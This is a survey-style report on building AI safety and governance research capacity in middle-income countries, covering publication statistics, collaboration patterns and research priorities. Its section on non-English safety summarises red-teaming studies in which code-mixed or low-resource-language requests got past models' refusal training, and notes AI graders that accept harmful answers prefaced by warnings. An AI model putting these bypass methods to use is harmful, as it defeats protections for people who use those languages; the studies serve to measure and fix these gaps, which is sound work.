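# AI Safety and Governance Research in Middle-Income Countries: Training, Posts, Funding and Influence on Global Rules

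## What research capacity means and which countries are in question

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety and governance research studies how AI systems harm people and how societies can prevent that harm. Middle-income countries are those the World Bank places between its low-income and high-income thresholds. Most of the world's people live in them, according to Our World in Data's *How does the World Bank classify countries by income?* *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) argues that many of these countries, with China as the notable exception, have to adopt AI systems that companies elsewhere designed for other conditions. To study those systems for itself, a country needs trained people, paid posts, money, computing power and a way for research to reach government ministries.

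### Safety research and governance research

AI safety research studies how AI systems cause harm, through accidents, misuse or loss of human control, and how to prevent it. Sources define its scope differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts wrote on the initiative of governments, defines a safe system as one that is unlikely to cause harm through malicious misuse or malfunction. *A new writing series* (Okolo, 2025) includes strategies and policies as well as research, and covers biased algorithms as well as threats to humanity's survival. The scope of the term is still disputed, and it affects which questions a country pays its researchers to study.

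One project is to adapt Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a well-known exam for language models, to Indian languages. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, and Okolo criticises it as a poor guide to how models perform in non-Western languages and settings. A team adapting the exam translates the questions, has native speakers check them, and replaces those that make sense only to people familiar with American law or history. It then gives a model matching questions in English and the Indian language and compares the share of correct answers. There is reason to expect a gap, since Bengio and colleagues report that current systems do worse in languages that are rarer in their training data. Such a test measures competence, but it bears on safety when people rely on the answers and a wrong one can hurt them.

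AI governance research studies the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that societies use, or could use, to control AI. A large example is the readiness assessment in the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which a group drawn from Chinese institutions wrote with contributors from several continents. The group used public information to assess 24 countries' preparedness for the risks of advanced AI against 22 indicators. On one indicator, fewer than 30% of the countries had a reasonably stable arrangement for reporting AI incidents and near misses. Because the assessment relies on public information, a reporting scheme that exists mainly on paper may look much like one that works. The group also warns against reading the results as a ranking.

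Governance research can also be much smaller in scale. Okolo and Raji compared a Nigerian AI bill with the European Union's AI Act and found that the bill provides for risk assessment but, unlike the Act, does not sort risks into levels. Such a comparison takes legal training and patience but almost no computing power.

Some questions need both kinds of research. Suppose a Kenyan health service offers patients a Swahili chatbot that a local firm built on a foreign company's model. Nurses and computer scientists write a few hundred questions in the words patients would use and ask the chatbot each one in Swahili and in English. Doctors mark the answers, separating harmless mistakes from advice that could injure someone. Lawyers work out whether the foreign developer, the local firm or the health service is liable when a patient follows bad advice.

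The lawyers need test results because liability may depend on whether the error came from the original model or from the firm's changes to it, and on whether the firm could have foreseen it. The testers need the lawyers to tell them what standard the chatbot has to meet. An error rate that would be tolerable in a general information leaflet might be negligent in a service that tells a mother whether to take her child to hospital. Research like this, which combines methods from two or more disciplines to answer one question, is called interdisciplinary.

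### Models, evaluations and norms

Much of the international debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The World Internet Conference deliberately sets no threshold of size or computing power for the frontier, so the boundary moves as the technology advances. According to Bengio and colleagues, developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Most researchers, even in rich countries, therefore study models that others built.

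How closely researchers can study a model depends on how its developer released it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its output. Anyone with suitable hardware can download the model, run it, alter it and examine its internal workings. With a closed model, outsiders can usually do little more than send requests and read the responses. The developer of an open-source model releases the weights along with things like the code and training data, though people disagree about which parts the label requires. Bengio and colleagues see significant benefits in open weights for people with few resources, but they also note that developers cannot recall such a model after releasing it and that users can remove its safeguards more easily.

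An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves, in the laboratory or in use. The adapted exam and the chatbot trial are both evaluations. Red-teaming is an evaluation in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. An uplift study compares people who attempt a task with an AI system's help against people who have less help, such as only an internet connection. Some governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that run tests like these. A system's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict its usefulness or risk afterwards, a problem that Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap".

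A global norm is a shared standard of conduct for states or companies. Treaties bind the states that join them, but declarations are generally not binding. Technical standards are often voluntary, though a company may find it costly to ignore them. Other norms spread through common practice, without a global agreement. Okolo and Raji cite the "Brussels effect", the tendency of European Union rules to become the working standard in countries that had no vote on them. They argue that the largest technology companies set standards in much the same way.

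### Person, organisation and national system

*Strengthening research capacity*, a guideline for development research, defines research capacity as including the ability to identify problems, set priorities, carry out sound studies, build lasting institutions and find solutions to a country's main problems. Choosing the problem is the easiest part to overlook. A laboratory whose staff competently run tests that a foreign partner designed has some research capacity, but it lacks a large part of it if nobody there could have decided that a different test mattered more.

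The same definition applies to individuals, research groups, institutions and whole countries, which for most purposes can be grouped into three levels. For a person, capacity means skill, such as being able to design an evaluation, judge whether a difference between two languages is real or noise, or read a draft law for loopholes. An organisation, usually a university or an institute, provides what a skilled person cannot provide alone, such as a salary that lasts beyond one grant, computing accounts, colleagues who catch mistakes, ethical review, and an office that can receive and account for money. The national system consists of the bodies and rules that determine what research the state pays for, on what terms researchers can use sensitive data, and whether a regulator has a duty or habit of reading the results.

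The Swahili chatbot shows how a gap at one level wastes effort at the others. If a fellowship trains an excellent evaluator but no university in the country has a post for one, the evaluator moves abroad or takes a job building software, and the country has paid for a skill it can't use. If the evaluator has a post but no budget for the doctors who mark the answers, the study doesn't get done. Even with both, the study may have no effect if no health regulator has the authority to act on it or staff who can follow the statistics. Conversely, if a ministry has money and wants advice but nobody in the country is trained to give it, the ministry will probably hire consultants from elsewhere.

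Waste is a matter of degree here. A determined researcher can work around a weak university for some years by joining a foreign team, and a good institute can sometimes reach a minister without a formal channel, but these workarounds tend to depend on particular people.

Efforts to build research capacity have not given equal attention to each level. The *Conceptual framework for systemic capacity strengthening for health policy and systems research* reports that writing on health research capacity concentrates on individuals and offers less on organisations and networks. *Research systems concepts actions and actors* reports that relatively few funders and international organisations work on research systems as a whole in sub-Saharan Africa. One likely reason is that a funder can count the people it has trained by the end of a grant, whereas a change in how a ministry uses research is slow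 and hard to credit to anyone.

### The middle-income group

The World Bank sorts countries by gross national income per person, which is everything a country's residents earn in a year divided by the population. It converts this figure into dollars using a method that smooths out short-term swings in exchange rates, and it revises the list every July. Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026) gives the thresholds that apply until the end of June 2027.

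| World Bank group | Income per person in 2025 | Some countries in it |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | $1,175 or less | Rwanda, Uganda |
| Lower-middle income | $1,176 to $4,635 | India, Kenya, Nigeria |
| Upper-middle income | $4,636 to $14,375 | China, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia |
| High income | More than $14,375 | Singapore, United Kingdom, United States |

The World Bank's two middle-income bands held 104 economies in its previous list, and none has left them since. The top of the middle-income range is about twelve times the bottom. China had an income of $14,230 per person, $145 short of the high-income line, according to Human Progress' *China nearly enters the World Bank's high-income group*. Nigeria had about $1,250, according to Financial Nigeria (2026). India, at $2,760, is much closer to Nigeria than to China.

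China may soon leave the middle-income group. *High-income status seen around corner* (Zhou and Ouyang, 2026) quotes a Chinese government economist who expects the country to reach high-income status within one to two years. Reclassification does not itself change a country's research capacity, and it can result from revised statistics. According to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026), Jordan moved from the lower-middle-income to the upper-middle-income group in July 2026 mainly because revised national accounts raised the estimated size of its economy by nearly 10%. Togo left the low-income group mainly because a census lowered its population estimate.

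A national average also hides differences within a country. Five Indian states would count as upper-middle-income on their own, according to an analysis in the Free Press Journal's *Five Indian states cross World Bank's upper-middle-income threshold*. Income per person also leaves out population size. A country of more than a billion people can pay for a large research institute, while a small country with the same average income would struggle to fund one department. So a finding about "middle-income countries" is of little use unless the reader knows which countries it came from. What works in China may not be feasible in Kenya, and India resembles each of them in some respects.

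### Other names for overlapping groups

Much of the literature uses other labels, which cover different sets of countries. "Developing country" is the usual term in United Nations diplomacy, where no income threshold defines it. In practice it covers low- and middle-income countries and the members of the Group of 77, a negotiating bloc that includes some wealthy states. Other bodies use the term more narrowly. The European Society for Medical Oncology's *Developing Country List* includes only low-income and lower-middle-income economies, which excludes Brazil, China and South Africa.

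"Global South" is looser still and mostly political. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) quotes India's technology minister on what AI safety means "for India and the Global South". That wording places India among a group of countries, arguably as their leader, without listing the others. Okolo and Raji define "Global Majority" as countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have suffered social and economic marginalisation and whose people others have treated as racial minorities. Because this definition depends on history, a country can grow rich and still meet it. Okolo discusses the United Arab Emirates, a high-income country, under this heading.

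The title of *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses the term "middle power". The term usually refers to a state's influence in world affairs, and many middle powers are rich.

These overlaps help explain why Singapore turns up so often in discussions of poorer countries. It is a high-income country by a wide margin, but it lies in Southeast Asia and belongs to the Group of 77. It has also been unusually active, and Okolo counted 25 AI governance initiatives from Singapore by early 2025. In January 2026 it released a governance framework for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision, and *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) identifies no other framework dedicated to them. Singapore's record is good evidence that a small state can do a lot in this field, but weak evidence about what Indonesia or Kenya could do,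 because Singapore had a rich country's budget and universities.

The questions for countries in the two middle bands are what they need in order to do their own research on AI safety and governance, and whether doing that research changes the rules they live under. A country might build a first-rate institute and still adopt rules from abroad unchanged. It might also gain a say in those rules through a large market or a bloc of votes, with hardly any research.

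## Where AI safety research is done today

The United States published more AI safety research articles than any other country from 2019 to 2024, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University in Washington. China ranked second and India fifth, and they were the only middle-income countries among the ten largest producers.

### How ETO counts articles

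ETO starts from a database of more than 280 million scholarly articles and keeps those with an English title or abstract. No accepted definition of AI safety research existed, so ETO wrote a deliberately broad one to decide which articles to count. It defines the field as research focused on making AI systems do their intended job "with minimal adverse side effects when deployed in real-world conditions". This covers work on hostile or unexpected inputs, biased systems, explanations of a model's output, alignment with human values, and monitoring, but usually not public policy. In the Swahili chatbot study, it would probably include the doctors' and computer scientists' tests but not the lawyers' work on liability.

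ETO's staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as safety research or not. Colleagues independently marked 256 of them using the same written definition, and the two sets of labels agreed 75% of the time. ETO then wrote 83 rules, mostly keyword searches, to roughly label thousands more articles, and trained a statistical model on the results. According to ETO's *Documentation* for the database, people had also marked 73% of the articles the model identified as safety research, and the model found 80% of the articles people had marked. If those rates hold across the whole database, more than a quarter of the articles counted as safety research don't belong there, and the model misses a fifth of those that do. These errors nearly cancel in the world total, which would be about 9% too high, but they may not cancel for an individual country.

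An article counts once for every country where at least one author's listed employer is based. ETO's *Documentation* for the Almanac, its public dashboard, gives the example of an article by two authors in Texas and one in Tokyo, which adds one article to the American total and one to the Japanese. Authors' nationality is ignored, so a Kenyan at a British university adds to Britain's count. If a large American project has one co-author employed in India, its article adds a full article to India's count.

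The table covers the eight countries in both of ETO's top-ten lists, one for all safety articles and one for highly cited ones. The last column gives the share of each country's safety articles that are highly cited.

| Country | Articles, 2019–2024 | Growth, 2019–2024 | Citations per article | Highly cited articles | Highly cited share of own output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 48.1 | 1,643 | 14% |
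| China | 6,772 | 365% | 35.5 | 916 | 14% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 32.3 | 264 | 10% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 37.8 | 313 | 13% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 13.0 | 100 | 4% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 137% | 39.8 | 209 | 14% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 177% | 50.9 | 230 | 19% |
| Italy | 1,047 | 176% | 25.5 | 100 | 10% |

### What the citation figures can show

India's safety articles average 13 citations each and American ones 48.1, but the comparison is unfair because India's articles tend to be newer and have had less time to collect citations. India published almost 16 times as many safety articles in 2024 as in 2019, an increase of 1,481%. If each country's output had grown at a steady rate, about 44% of India's articles would date from 2024 alone, compared with 21% of the American ones.

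The highly cited group largely removes this problem. ETO defines it as the 10% of articles in each year with the most citations, so an article from 2024 is compared only with others from 2024. A country whose articles were cited at the world's average rate would have 10% of its output in the group. The United States has 1,643 of its 11,829 articles in the group, or 13.9%, and China has 13.5%. India has 100 of 2,327, or 4.3%, and would have about 233 at the average rate. Italy has as many highly cited articles as India from less than half the output.

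So the age of India's articles doesn't explain the whole gap, and the gap doesn't seem to be limited to safety research. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) compared eleven countries and the European Union across all AI research. Within that group, India had about 13% of all publications in 2025 but only about 8% of the high-impact ones. China had about 38% of publications and 48% of the high-impact ones.

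The 4% shows that other researchers have taken up India's safety articles less than those of the other large producers, but it does not show that Indian research is worse. As Hung points out, citations measure attention, which also depends on language, the size of a field and national citing habits, and articles that are already well cited tend to attract more citations. Citations do not directly measure whether a study is rigorous, new or reproducible. A careful adaptation of a language-model exam to Indian languages may interest mainly people who work on those languages, while a routine paper with a co-author at a famous American laboratory starts with a larger audience. Whatever the reason, the lower uptake could matter for a country hoping to shape rules through expert opinion.

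Tsinghua University in Beijing published 588 safety articles in the period and had 145 in the highly cited group, more than any other organisation in the world. The Chinese Academy of Sciences is in the top ten on both measures, and three Chinese companies (Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu) are among the ten most prolific firms. No Indian university or company is on any of these lists, so India's articles must come from many organisations with modest output or from a few that just miss the lists.

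### Gaps in the data and the falling American share

The English-language filter affects China most. ETO warns that Chinese authors often publish in Chinese and that it has lost access to much of that literature, so the real Chinese total is higher by an unknown amount. The filter also removes work published entirely in Portuguese, Spanish or Indonesian, although articles with an English abstract are included. Some articles list no employer for their authors. In the underlying database, 28% of distinct organisations have no country attached, and their articles can count toward the world total without counting toward any country's. ETO also warns that data for the latest two years may be materially incomplete, which would undercount a fast-growing producer like India more than a slow-growing one.

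ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* put the American share of AI safety research at 40%, an older figure that is still in circulation. It covered about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022. The next release, *Still a drop in the bucket*, covered about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023 and put the share at 30%. The current figure is 21% of roughly 56,000 articles. China's share was 12% in all three releases, so the fall in the American share does not reflect China catching up. It also does not necessarily mean that American research has collapsed.

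Part of the fall is probably real, because American output grew by only 66% between 2019 and 2024, while output from every other country in the top ten at least doubled. But slower growth can't explain why the American count also fell, from about 13,500 articles implied by the earlier release (30% of 45,000) to 11,829 in the current one. The count should have risen, because the current release drops 2018 and adds 2024, a much busier year.

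The most likely explanation is a change in the data. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes a new method for matching authors to organisations and countries, and warns that corrections lowered some publication counts. ETO also stopped using Web of Science, a commercial database, which removed about 7% of ETO's articles. It found the loss fairly even across regions, so the American count would fall but the American share would change little. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* confirms that the 2019–2024 figures use the corrected affiliations. The 40% and the 21% come from different years and different versions of the database, so the difference between them should not be treated as a trend.

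### Safety research and AI research as a whole

Safety research made up about 2% of all AI research in ETO's 2018–2023 data. Countries rank quite differently in AI research as a whole than in safety research. According to Hung, China accounted for 35.9% of the world's AI publications in 2025, the United States for 12.0% and India for 9.8%. India's share was 1.1% in 2000.

China's 36% share of AI research and 12% share of safety research aren't directly comparable, because Hung and ETO count articles differently. The gap alone therefore doesn't show that China neglects safety. Hung used fractional counting, which divides the credit for each article among its authors' countries. If four of six authors work in the United States, one in China and one in France, the United States gets four-sixths of an article and the others get one-sixth each. ETO would give each country a whole article. Hung's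 source also isn't limited to English. But ETO found in earlier data, using only English-language articles, that Chinese authors were less common in safety research than in AI research generally, so some of the gap is probably real.

### Countries outside the top ten

ETO's tables have no figures for Brazil, South Africa, Kenya, Indonesia or Mexico. None of the five can have more safety articles than Japan, which is tenth with 931, or more highly cited ones than South Korea, which is tenth with 99. The true numbers may be far lower. Hung's figures for AI research in general show that China, India, the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore produced about 82% of publications in 2025. That leaves about 18% for all other countries, including rich ones such as Australia and Switzerland.

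*Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety* (Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan, 2025) analysed 608 publications from 1995 to June 2025 that used "AI safety" or "safe AI" in their title, abstract or keywords. The publications came from Scopus, a large index of academic work. The United States accounted for 37%, the United Kingdom 19%, China 8% and India 4%. African countries together accounted for about 2%, or roughly twelve publications, and Latin American countries about 1%, or roughly six.

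These numbers are so low partly because of the search terms. A team in São Paulo that tests a credit-scoring system for racial bias does safety research under ETO's definition, but may never call it that. Azmi and colleagues in effect counted people who see themselves as part of an AI safety field, and almost none of them work in Africa or Latin America.

Data on governance research, which ETO mostly leaves out, is no better. *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act* (2025) counted 510 publications and sorted them by the kind of AI system they covered. The United States had 84, China 76 and India 12. South Africa is listed with five on education and two on managing workers. With numbers this small, one productive research group could change a country's rank.

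The available evidence on Kenya covers activity rather than publications. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) uses the Global Index on Responsible AI, a survey of 138 countries, and reports no evidence of local efforts on AI safety in 30 African countries. Kenya was the only African country with evidence of all three of government frameworks, government actions and work by organisations outside government. However, a government can sign up to a framework without funding any research.

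Better numbers would be fairly easy to get. ETO's *Documentation* for a separate tool says ETO has applied the same safety classifier to OpenAlex, a free database of publications. A researcher in Nairobi or Jakarta could use it to count their own country's articles, though the count would have the same errors as ETO's published tables.

### Who works with whom

A country's output also depends on its foreign partners, since a joint article counts in full for each country. In *Connected, but on whose terms?*, Steinert, Reyes-González and Tavares (2026) studied international co-authorship in AI across 185 countries from 2015 to 2024. They used a leading-partner network. Such a network typically links each country to the foreign country with which it writes the most papers, showing which countries are hubs and which depend on them.

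Participation widened over the decade. India's activity rose sharply, Saudi Arabia joined the leading countries and Singapore became a gateway for South-eastern Asia. But countries still differed greatly in the range of partners they could turn to and in the continuity of their research. New centres often concentrated activity within their own regions, so a smaller country might come to depend on a nearby hub as much as it had on a distant one. Steinert and colleagues call this pattern "hierarchical integration", in which more countries join the system but on unequal terms. The study covers AI research in five fields, so it is only indirect evidence about safety research.

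In 2021, researchers in Italy wrote 198 AI papers with French co-authors and researchers in Tunisia wrote 52, but these made up almost 15% of Tunisia's international papers and about 5% of Italy's (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026, *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*). Tunisia therefore relies more on France, and would be affected much more if French funding for joint projects ended.

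To allow for such differences in size, Gallo and colleagues compared the ties between each pair of countries with those in a randomised network, in which each country kept, on average, the same total number of joint papers and partners. They counted a tie as significant if it was much stronger than chance would produce. Between 2017 and 2021 the United States had significant ties with 46 countries and China with 17, mostly neighbours or old allies such as Pakistan and Vietnam. The long-run trend favours China, however. Brazil has drawn closer to China since 2000. India has also drawn closer to China and moved away from the United States, though Indian and American researchers still write more papers together than chance would predict. Indonesia has strengthened its co-authorship ties with the United States and its citation ties with China.

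China and the United States work together less than their size would predict, even though the number of their joint papers has grown. This helps to reconcile Gallo and colleagues with *Global AI Governance Must Start With Global AI Knowledge Creation*, an opinion piece in Envoy by Steinert, Reyes-González and Tavares. It describes the link between the two countries as the most dynamic in the world, including in AI safety, and partnerships among poorer countries as scarce. Two countries can collaborate more than any other pair and still do so less than expected for such large producers of research. Their collaboration may also have weakened since. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 1.4 million AI publications and found that international collaboration peaked in 2017–2021. They describe the years from 2022 to 2025 as a "strategic bifurcation".

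For a country like Tunisia or Indonesia, a long list of joint papers is therefore weak evidence of research capacity. Steinert and colleagues propose asking whether collaboration leaves local institutions stronger, allows a real choice of partners, and gives local researchers more say in what to study.

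## Which research questions these countries can take up

Researchers who gain more say over what they study must first choose how widely to define AI safety. A narrow definition covers severe risks from frontier models, such as large-scale misuse or loss of human control. A wider one adds harms that AI already causes, including surveillance, biased decisions, lost jobs and environmental damage from data centres.

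### The dispute over scope

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) calls the narrow definition of AI safety the "Catastrophic Conception" and notes that many texts use it without saying so. *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025) uses the broader definition.

The best argument for the narrow definition is that some harms can't be undone. A bank can correct a biased credit model and compensate people, but nobody could take back a pandemic that a model had helped someone design, so the research has to come first. AI can also harm poorer countries that are far from the leading laboratories. Ee and Kraprayoon (2025), in *AI safety needs Southeast Asia's expertise and engagement*, point to the region's scam industry, where hundreds of thousands of people work, many of them victims of trafficking. AI agents could let these gangs run far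 more scams at once. In one early test, agents completed a scam from start to finish 36% of the time.

Countries with weak defences have more to lose from such attacks. Wiaterek and colleagues report that a 2022 ransomware attack cost Costa Rica, then an upper-middle-income country, about 2.4% of its annual economic output. They also put the cost of cybercrime to African countries in 2021 at 10% of output, or $4.12 billion, but these two figures can't both be right because $4.12 billion is well under 1% of Africa's annual output.

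Supporters of the wide definition can answer that present harms fall on their own citizens and that researchers elsewhere have little reason to study them. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) focuses mainly on future systems, but it also cites reports of AI surveillance of journalists, politicians and activists in Uganda and Zimbabwe. A local researcher can document such a system now, and a local court may be able to stop it. Forecasts about future models are harder to check, and foreign companies make most of the decisions about those models.

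Some critics go further and argue that talk of human extinction distracts from these harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) replies that many people who worry about extinction also worry about present harms, and that a wider range of risks strengthens the case for regulating now. That reply works less well for a research budget than it does for public debate, because a ministry that can pay for five researchers has to choose what they work on.

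The choice between the narrow and the wide field affects whom a country needs to train. The narrow field needs machine-learning engineers who can test a model for dangerous abilities, along with specialists in computer security, biology and arms control. The wide field also needs linguists, labour economists, human-rights lawyers and public-health researchers. Many universities already train people in these further disciplines, who would mainly need to learn enough about AI to apply their methods to it. Some topics, such as AI-assisted fraud, belong to both fields, and a country with few researchers could sensibly start with these.

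### Safety in languages other than English

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, mostly using examples in English and a few other major languages. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) brings together several studies by a group based largely at the Indian Institute of Technology Kharagpur. In one study, the researchers rewrote harmful English requests in the mixed language that many people use every day, such as Hindi and English in the same sentence. The requests got past the safety training about 9% of the time in English and 69% in mixed language.

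Other studies find similar gaps. *LSR* (2026) tested harmful requests in four West African languages, worded as a native speaker might word them. Models refused about 90% of the English versions but only 35% to 55% of the West African ones. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, cites an earlier finding that translating requests into languages with little training text bypassed the safeguards of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, 79% of the time.

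However, a much larger study, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), found that some models give unsafe answers most often in English. It tested 61 configurations of commercial models, counting the same model with a different randomness setting as another configuration. Each configuration received 315 harmful prompts ten times in each of ten languages, and another AI model graded the 1.9 million responses. English had the highest rate of unsafe answers for 22 configurations, including all 16 of xAI's Grok, which gave unsafe answers 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

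A single failure rate mixes several causes, so Zhang and colleagues separated them with a formula borrowed from educational testing:

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The first inner bracket describes the model, where θ is its general safety and δ is its advantage or handicap in the language. The second describes the request, where β is its difficulty in English, γ is the overall difficulty of the language, and τ is any extra difficulty this request has in this language. The factor α measures how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones. When the two inner brackets are equal, the model has an even chance of responding safely.

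The τ term shows where local knowledge is most useful. After allowing for the language as a whole, 44% of the requests were harder for models to handle safely in Javanese than in English, and 34% were harder in Swahili. In the other seven languages, the share was between 17% and 27%. Some of the extra difficulty came from bad translation. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali found noticeable problems in 11% of the 945 translations they checked, including one where "hot-wire a car" became "warm a car". They also examined 30 unusually difficult prompts with perfect translations and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12.

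A model's failure to answer a harmful request can also be mistaken for a safe refusal. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) tested six models with 400 prompts in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Much of the apparent safety came from models failing to engage with the request, and in Yoruba the main obstacle was comprehension. Zhang and colleagues checked Grok for the same problem and found it in only 2.2% of cases. Both results can be right because they come from different models and languages. But a model that is harmless in Yoruba because it understands little may become dangerous when its Yoruba improves, so researchers have to repeat the test with each new model.

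Safety testing also still requires human graders. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by national safety institutes, including Kenya's. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two open-weight models in ten languages. On average, human graders found 85% of one model's responses acceptable and 74% of the other's, and most languages scored slightly below English. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points, depending on the type of harm. An AI judge disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of responses in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, an Indian language. It often accepted responses that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. The institutes ran the test only once per language, with few graders, so the ranking of languages is less reliable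 than the finding about the AI judge.

The errors can be subtle. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), an AI judge treated an English phrase about people who are "still learning" as equivalent to a Swahili one that dismisses their behaviour as childishness. A native speaker marked the two as different because the Swahili word is harsher.

### Looking inside open-weight models

Failure rates show that a model's safeguards are weaker in some languages than in others. To explain why, researchers have to examine the model's internal workings, which they can do on modest hardware if the model is open-weight.

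*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compared the internal patterns that harmful prompts produce in different languages. Within the same language, literal translations and culturally adapted versions produced similar patterns, but these patterns were only weakly connected to the one that safety training had created for English. A model may therefore understand a harmful request without linking it to the reason for refusing. The evidence is correlational, so a stronger test would change the internal pattern directly and check whether the model then refused.

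Banerjee and colleagues identified the attention heads most responsible for a language model's harmful answers in a given language and adjusted only those. Attention heads are small components that determine how much each word influences the processing of others. Changing about 3% of a model's parameters improved safety in all ten languages they tested, and the model kept its scores on general exams such as MMLU.

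The same group found that when a request mixed languages, the model's attention shifted from the dangerous words to harmless ones nearby. Detecting this shift and restoring attention to the dangerous words recovered about 80% of the lost safety. Banerjee and colleagues are summarising their own group's results, so replication elsewhere would be valuable. Their work still shows that a team based mainly in India can do technical alignment research without training a large model from scratch.

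Factual corrections made to a model in English reportedly often failed to carry over to Hindi, Tamil and Kannada. If the same is true of safety fixes, a regulator in India can't assume that a fix announced by a foreign developer protects people who use the model in those languages.

Another option is to put a filter in front of the model instead of changing the model itself. *AfriGuard* (2026) describes a filter trained for African languages, and developers in Thailand have built a similar one for Thai. A filter is cheaper to update than a model, but somebody has to decide what it blocks, and *AfriGuard* warns that preset categories of harm may not fit every society.

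Findings from open-weight models may not hold for closed frontier models that were trained differently, and outsiders usually can't check whether they do.

### Systems in use

Language tests assess only the model's answer, but a health ministry also needs to know whether nurses follow it, whether patients understand it and whether their health improves.

One evaluation of AI for reading fetal ultrasound scans used images from hospitals in Malawi, Egypt, Uganda, Ghana and Algeria. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that a team in Barcelona led the study and ran it on a single consumer-grade graphics processor. Ten clinicians and researchers from African institutions were credited as co-authors for collecting images, but none had a role in design or analysis. A lack of hardware clearly did not keep them out of that work. The study also tested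 the system only on images that hospitals had supplied, so it does not show what happens when a tired midwife with a queue of patients has to act on the result.

Researchers could answer that with a field trial, drawing lots to decide which clinics receive the tool first, then comparing missed diagnoses and unnecessary referrals with those in clinics still waiting for it. The trial would need ethical approval, good patient records and months of staff time, but little computing power. India, Brazil, South Africa and Kenya already run large trials of drugs and vaccines, so they have many of the people and procedures such a study needs.

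Simulation falls between a language test and a field trial. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a second joint exercise by the safety institutes, to which Kenya's institute contributed Swahili tests of AI agents. Some of the simulated users had bad intentions, some gave ambiguous instructions, and some made innocent requests that would cause harm if an agent carried them out carelessly. The last two groups matter a great deal for a bank or clinic, because most of its users mean no harm.

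### Data centres, data work and procurement

Legal and policy research can begin with powers that a government already has. A state can regulate the data centres on its territory, set wages for data workers and decide what it requires of companies that sell it AI. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) examined the first two powers and argued from them that countries which look like bystanders could affect whether advanced AI causes a global catastrophe. Their main examples are India and Singapore, but only India is a middle-income country.

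The argument has three technical parts and one diplomatic part. Companies may train dangerous models in these countries' data centres, which would make local rules important. Developers also depend on workers there for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's responses and the developer trains the model towards the responses those people prefer. Local developers could also fine-tune an open-weight model, meaning train it further, into something more dangerous. The diplomatic part rests on the role of developing countries in earlier treaties.

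For each technical part, the paper proposes rules that legal researchers could develop. Governments could require data centres to identify their customers and report large training runs, and could carry out surprise inspections. They could raise data workers' pay and require psychological support for them. They could also require developers who fine-tune the most advanced models to assess the risks and report them to a public agency.

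Some of the premises have held up better than others. The premise about data centres was partly a forecast, since Abungu and colleagues accepted that OpenAI had trained GPT-3 and GPT-4 in the United States. They took ten megawatts as the minimum size for a site that could train a leading model, and listed several developing countries with sites that probably met it. That threshold is now far too low, because the sites that train today's leading models draw hundreds of megawatts or more. India could still become a host, because Amazon and Microsoft have each announced plans for more than a gigawatt there. The premise is much weaker for Kenya or South Africa. It clearly holds for China, but China also builds frontier models itself.

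Hosting a data centre also gives a government only limited control, because a company that dislikes its inspections can train its model in another country. The 2023 paper itself presents American regulation as the main way to control American companies. A host state has real leverage only if the company can't easily leave, or if several hosts adopt the same rules.

The premise about human feedback is partly true. In 2023 a contractor was reportedly paying Kenyan data workers about $13 to $16 a day for labelling. AI systems have since taken over some of this judging, a possibility the paper allowed for. Zhang and colleagues, for example, had an AI model grade responses and had people check a sample of 300. They were grading for research rather than training, but developers have the same reason to save money. Human judgement is still hard to replace in languages where AI judges are weak. Adan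 and colleagues report that automated scoring in the joint exercise on agents was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. Speakers of those languages may keep some bargaining power, though over a smaller part of the process.

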